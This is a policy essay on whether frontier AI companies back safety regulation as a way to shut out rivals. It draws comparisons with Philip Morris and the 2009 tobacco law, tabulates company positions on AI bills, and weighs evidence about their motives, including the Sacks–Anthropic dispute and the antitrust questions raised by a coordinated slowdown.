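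Macedoni and Weinberger tested three other explanations. Large companies might lobby for a rule to shape it, to advertise their own reliability, or to improve their reputation. The researchers used lobbying spending, research spending, and ratings of companies' environmental and social records as proxies for these motives, and the link with size remained. None of the proxies measures whether executives believe a rule is necessary. The data also may not distinguish a company that supports a mild bill to prevent a harsh one from a company that wants harsh rules.

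The study also doesn't cover startups. The 2024 draft was limited to companies with public accounts, whose sales averaged $19 billion a year, so many of its smaller companies are large by ordinary standards. Besides size, debt and the type of assets also mattered. Companies with a lot of debt and physical equipment tended to oppose regulation, while those with mostly intangible assets tended to support it. A frontier lab has some of both traits, since its know-how is intangible but its long-term computing contracts can be about as hard to escape as debt.

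### Philip Morris and the Baptists

Macedoni and Weinberger give Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, as an example of a company that wanted regulation. In 2009, it supported a law that gave the FDA authority over tobacco, and critics called the law the Marlboro Monopoly Act. Philip Morris had 50.4% of the American cigarette market at the end of 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*. The next two largest companies, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, argued that the law would preserve Philip Morris's market share, The Washington Times (2009) reported.

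Some of the law's advantages for Philip Morris did not come from fixed costs. The Washington Examiner's *The Marlboro Monopoly Act of 2009* (2009) pointed out that restrictions on advertising make it hard to launch a new brand. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) reported that the law also exempted tobacco products already on sale in February 2007 from the approval it required for later ones. That exemption made approval a barrier to entry even by Stigler's narrow definition.

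Philip Morris is also unusual because outsiders can read its plans. Glantz and colleagues drew on millions of pages of internal industry documents that had become public. In 1996, the company started Project Sunrise, an 11-year plan to restore its reputation, keep its political influence and attract good staff. In a 1998 legal paper, the company imagined the government taking over responsibility for informing smokers about the risks, which Glantz and colleagues thought would help shift liability away from cigarette makers. They also argued that even a perfect law would help the market leader, because it would tend to preserve the status quo. But the motives they found in the documents were mostly about reputation, political survival and lawsuits, so their evidence for a plan to drive out competitors is weaker than their evidence that the law favored the leader.

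In an internal memo from 2000, cited in *Thank You for Regulating* (2014), Philip Morris supported "sensible regulation" that respected adults' right to smoke. The 2009 law barred the FDA from banning cigarettes or reducing their nicotine to zero, and it gave the industry three nonvoting seats on the agency's scientific advisory committee. The company thus accepted new costs in exchange for protection from rules that could have destroyed its business.

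More than 1,000 health and faith-based groups also backed the law, according to the Congressional Record (2009). The economist Bruce Yandle had described such alliances in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, which gives politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down the competition.

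Yandle got the idea from his work as a government economist in the late 1970s. He had expected to teach regulators some economics and help industries escape costly rules. To his surprise, many regulators already knew the economics, and some industry representatives feared he would get rid of the rules.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, applies the theory to AI and casts advocates of AI safety as the Baptists. The comparison helps explain how a rule might pass, but Yandle's theory doesn't depend on whether the Baptists are right. Smoking kills people regardless of what Philip Morris hoped to gain. People who oppose a rule for profit can also find allies who oppose it on principle. For example, an investor in AI companies and a campaigner for open-source software might both fight the same safety bill.

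### What AI companies asked for

Large AI companies are publicly divided over the safety rules that lawmakers proposed, though one would expect them to support those rules if they were using them to keep rivals out.

| Date | Proposal | In favor | Against, or seeking lighter duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | EU duties on general-purpose models | – | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Mistral |
| May 2023 | US license for the most capable models | OpenAI | IBM |
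| August 2024 | California SB 1047 | xAI's Elon Musk; Anthropic, with doubts | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| June 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Summer 2025 | Signing the EU's Code of Practice | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | Meta refused; xAI signed only the safety chapter |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Anthropic | Technology trade groups; OpenAI sought an alternative way to comply |
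| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | OpenAI and Anthropic, after the governor had it cut back | A political group funded by AI investors |

The best evidence for the critics is Sam Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. Licensing can delay a newcomer that has no other product to sell, so an incumbent might want it. But Altman also asked the senators to spare smaller companies and open-source projects. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI was far larger by then and had more to protect, so its retreat from licensing counts against the theory that it wanted licensing to keep rivals out. But it may have retreated because it concluded that an administration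 hostile to regulation would never create a licensing system.

In Europe, OpenAI had already asked for lighter treatment in a 2022 white paper, which argued that GPT-3, its leading model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) treats the white paper as an example of possible regulatory capture. If so, OpenAI was trying to reduce its own duties, which would not have hurt its rivals.

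Small companies can also seek rules that suit them. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that two experts independently recalled lobbying by Cédric O, a former French official who became a co-founder of the startup Mistral, for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company.

SB 1047 was a good test because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Most of the companies it would have regulated opposed it. OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor that Congress should handle the subject. Anthropic first asked legislators to drop a planned state agency and to punish companies for catastrophes they caused instead of prescribing precautions. After the legislature made some of these changes, Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said the company wasn't certain.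 Musk said the decision was tough but supported the bill, even though his own company would have had to comply.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before it became law. The law's heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the endorsement did nothing to burden small startups. The law could still have burdened Anthropic's large rivals, because Anthropic already published a safety framework and a competitor without one would have had more work to do. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to operate at the same level.

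OpenAI asked California's governor to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with the federal government. This would have spared OpenAI some duplicate work without hurting startups.

The record is also mixed on federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state AI laws. That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to ban such laws for ten years. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, calling it far too blunt, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. A single national standard would save both large and small companies money, so a company's support for one is weak evidence of its attitude to rivals.

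In the same March 2025 submission, OpenAI proposed that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese-made models that violated users' privacy or created security risks, and it described DeepSeek as state-controlled. The security concern may be sincere, but the ban would have hurt competitors directly, and some of OpenAI's cheapest competition comes from Chinese open-weight models. The dispute over these models was still going in July 2026, when an industry coalition defended open weights. Some of its members also stood to gain, since cloud companies can earn money by running open-weight models for customers.

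### Sacks against Anthropic

The best-known accusation of capture came in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay comparing AI to "a real and mysterious creature" and arguing that people were right to fear it. Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

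Amodei answered in a public statement a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 spared companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and argued that it made no sense for Anthropic to harm startups because they were among its most important customers. The first point is a good answer to the claim that this particular law would severely harm small companies. The second is weaker, because a startup that buys access to Claude is not a rival of Anthropic's. A rule that made open-weight models harder to use could push more startups to buy from Anthropic. Amodei's answer therefore leaves open whether Anthropic would benefit from rules that burdened other developers.

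The argument resumed in September 2026, when Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slower AI development. Altman and Musk both responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Amodei wanted the major companies to slow down together and to prove it by giving outside evaluators, such as those at METR, desks, badges and laptops in their offices. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, says Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day. On September 21, OpenAI called for international technical standards led by the United States, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026).

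Sacks accused the companies of trying to form a cartel and disputed METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Others on the right shared his concern. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, called the result "regulatory robbery", arguing that big business had created the rules and so had no need to capture them. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, warned that rules pushed by Anthropic and OpenAI could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026).

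Lonsdale gave this warning even though he invests in Anthropic and would share the profits if the rules did make it part of an oligopoly. But he is also a venture capitalist with other companies to protect, so he wasn't necessarily arguing against his own interest.

Critics on the left objected more to who was proposing the rules than to regulation itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called President Trump foolish for thinking no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. People can mean opposite things by "regulatory capture", since someone who accepts Karpf's argument would want public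 officials to write stricter rules, while someone persuaded by Sacks would want fewer rules.

### A safety agreement or a cartel?

Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, which bars agreements to restrict competition. Amodei wrote that it would help "for antitrust reasons" if the US government mediated the discussions or at least made them possible. Erickson considers this the best evidence for Sacks's case, since it shows that Amodei knows the talks would otherwise be a legal problem. But a careful company would say the same before meeting competitors for any purpose, and having officials present makes a secret deal harder.

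AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed a way to organize safety talks in the meantime. A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July 2026 is much narrower than the requested exemption and would protect labs that share information about threats, according to Mills. Labs can tell each other how criminals got past a filter, for example, without agreeing on when to release their next models.

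A slowdown could make the leading labs richer without harming any smaller company. Suppose two labs each spend $10 billion a year on research because whichever spends less will lose customers to the other. If they agree to spend $7 billion each, neither loses customers and each makes $3 billion more in profit. The agreement might give them time to make their models safer, but customers would wait longer for better models. This is ordinary collusion, whereas in Hviid and Olczak's model companies accept higher costs to get rid of a rival.

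A slowdown that bound only the leaders would help the companies behind them. The best open-weight model is about three months behind on Raschka's measure. If the leaders stopped for that long and its developer kept up its pace, it would catch up. The developer might slow down too, since followers learn a lot from the leaders' models, but it would be unlikely to fall further behind. A slowdown would shut followers out only if it came with rules that also held them back. Whether the leaders ask for such rules is therefore better evidence about their motives than the request for an exemption.

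If a few large labs wrote the technical standards, they could also favor themselves by choosing tests that their own models already passed or requiring a process that only a large staff could follow. They would have less opportunity to do this if small developers, independent researchers and officials also had votes on the standards body. Industry representatives on the FDA's tobacco committee have no vote, but Glantz and colleagues still wanted them removed, noting that tobacco companies had used their seats on an earlier government working group on smoking to track and influence officials' plans.

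### Capture that weakens the rules

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mainly in the United States. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak AI regulation or none at all, which is a different worry from Sacks's. Interviewees mentioned attempts to widen the EU's exemption for open-source models and to raise its compute thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced.

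Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted that it was happening. One thought AI developers had no reason to build regulatory barriers yet because they hadn't turned their products into a successful business. That reason is out of date now that Anthropic takes in billions of dollars a quarter. An economist gave a less dated reason, which was that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

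The interviews are evidence of what informed people believed, and there were only 17 of them. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the companies had no chance to explain themselves. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues caution against saying it has while the debate is still going on. They define capture as requiring both industry influence and a policy that harms the public interest, so lobbying alone isn't enough.

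The interviewees thought the most important channel of influence was agenda-setting, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. A company can steer officials' attention toward some risks and away from others, or publish a voluntary safety policy that lawmakers then use as a starting point. This makes it hard to tell whether a company influenced a law. California's requirement to publish a safety framework resembles what Anthropic was already doing, which could mean that Anthropic influenced the law or that legislators thought its practice was good.

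In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued that AI safety rules are at particular risk of capture. According to Dickinson, one reason for concern is that agencies lack the expertise to regulate new technologies and have to ask the industry for guidance. Many of the few people who understand how frontier labs work are employed by them. But companies can persuade officials who lack expertise to drop a rule as easily as to adopt one.

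The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* lists 27 patterns of corporate influence and identifies 249 cases that fit them in 100 articles about the EU AI Act and three international AI summits. The cases show how many forms influence can take, but not how often companies succeed, because the researchers chose events where lobbying was likely and relied on what the articles reported.

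### Who pays for the opposition?

Wei and colleagues note that accusations of capture can serve the accuser's interests, and Andreessen Horowitz is one of their examples. In 2023, the firm said it would donate to candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". One interviewee said many elected officials took this to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. The firm has invested in OpenAI as well as in startups, so its interests are not only those of small companies.

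In August 2025, the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict state AI laws. It soon began campaigning against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, in a race for Congress. OpenAI publicly supported the final version of that law while Brockman was funding the campaign against its sponsor. Brockman gave the money personally, but his donation still makes OpenAI's endorsement weaker evidence of the company's views. Anthropic funded the opposing side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

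Erickson argues that "the people who own Anthropic also fund the movement demanding that Anthropic be regulated". He names two early investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who have also given heavily to AI safety groups. He wrongly says that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, which Tallinn led. The overlap between investors and donors is real, but a donor might fund campaigns for regulation either because he expected rules to raise Anthropic's value, or because he feared AI and had invested in Anthropic as the lab that seemed most careful.

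The largest technology companies have much bigger lobbying budgets. Eleven of them together spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Sludge (2026). That total covers every subject they lobbied on, and public disclosures make it hard to isolate spending on AI. *Feeling the Elephant*, cainhillier's analysis of the disclosures, attributes this difficulty partly to how many different products large technology companies sell.

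### Which positions would reveal a motive?

A company that fears AI and a company that wants fewer competitors could both support an audit requirement, so telling them apart requires looking for rules that only one of them would want.

The treatment of small companies is one such test. A lab trying to exclude startups would resist a revenue exemption, and Anthropic endorsed a law that contained one. Anthropic's October 2026 draft bill is less reassuring, because its reported threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover many more companies behind the frontier than the state laws do. A lab worried about safety could defend the lower threshold by arguing that better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing. That argument would be more convincing if the lab also offered to pay for those companies' tests. A fee on the largest developers that funded free testing for smaller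 ones would make models safer without excluding anyone, and a company that wanted audits only to hinder its rivals would have no reason to support it.

Erickson proposes a test based on whether the rules a company supports impose fixed or variable costs. In his essay, Amodei called for audits, which are mostly a fixed cost, but left out product liability, which is mostly a variable one. Macedoni and Weinberger's theory predicts that a company seeking an advantage would make that choice. But in 2024, Anthropic asked California to rely more on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes and less on rules made in advance. Given that earlier request, one essay is weak evidence that Anthropic is seeking an advantage, though a company that consistently supported audits and fought liability would fit Erickson's theory well.

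In July 2023, when Anthropic was a two-year-old company with little revenue, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that AI models needed mandatory testing and auditing. He still thinks so now that Anthropic is a market leader. This consistency is some evidence of sincerity, because the costs of testing and auditing would have been much heavier for Anthropic than for Google in 2023. It isn't conclusive, since Anthropic may have expected to become one of the leaders.

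It is harder to judge how strictly a company wants to be regulated itself. If Hashim is right that Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder to stop a dangerous release, the bill is more like Philip Morris's strategy than an attempt to shut out startups. Philip Morris accepted regulation but kept the regulator from banning its main product. A lab that feared its own models would want officials to be able to block them even if the lab disagreed.

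Internal documents would be better evidence than these public positions. Glantz and colleagues used Philip Morris's own papers to trace its reasons for wanting regulation back to the 1990s. Researchers have no comparable archive on AI companies' lobbying, and the official disclosures are a poor substitute. Macedoni and Weinberger found that most lobbying reports don't make clear whether the company was for or against the rule.
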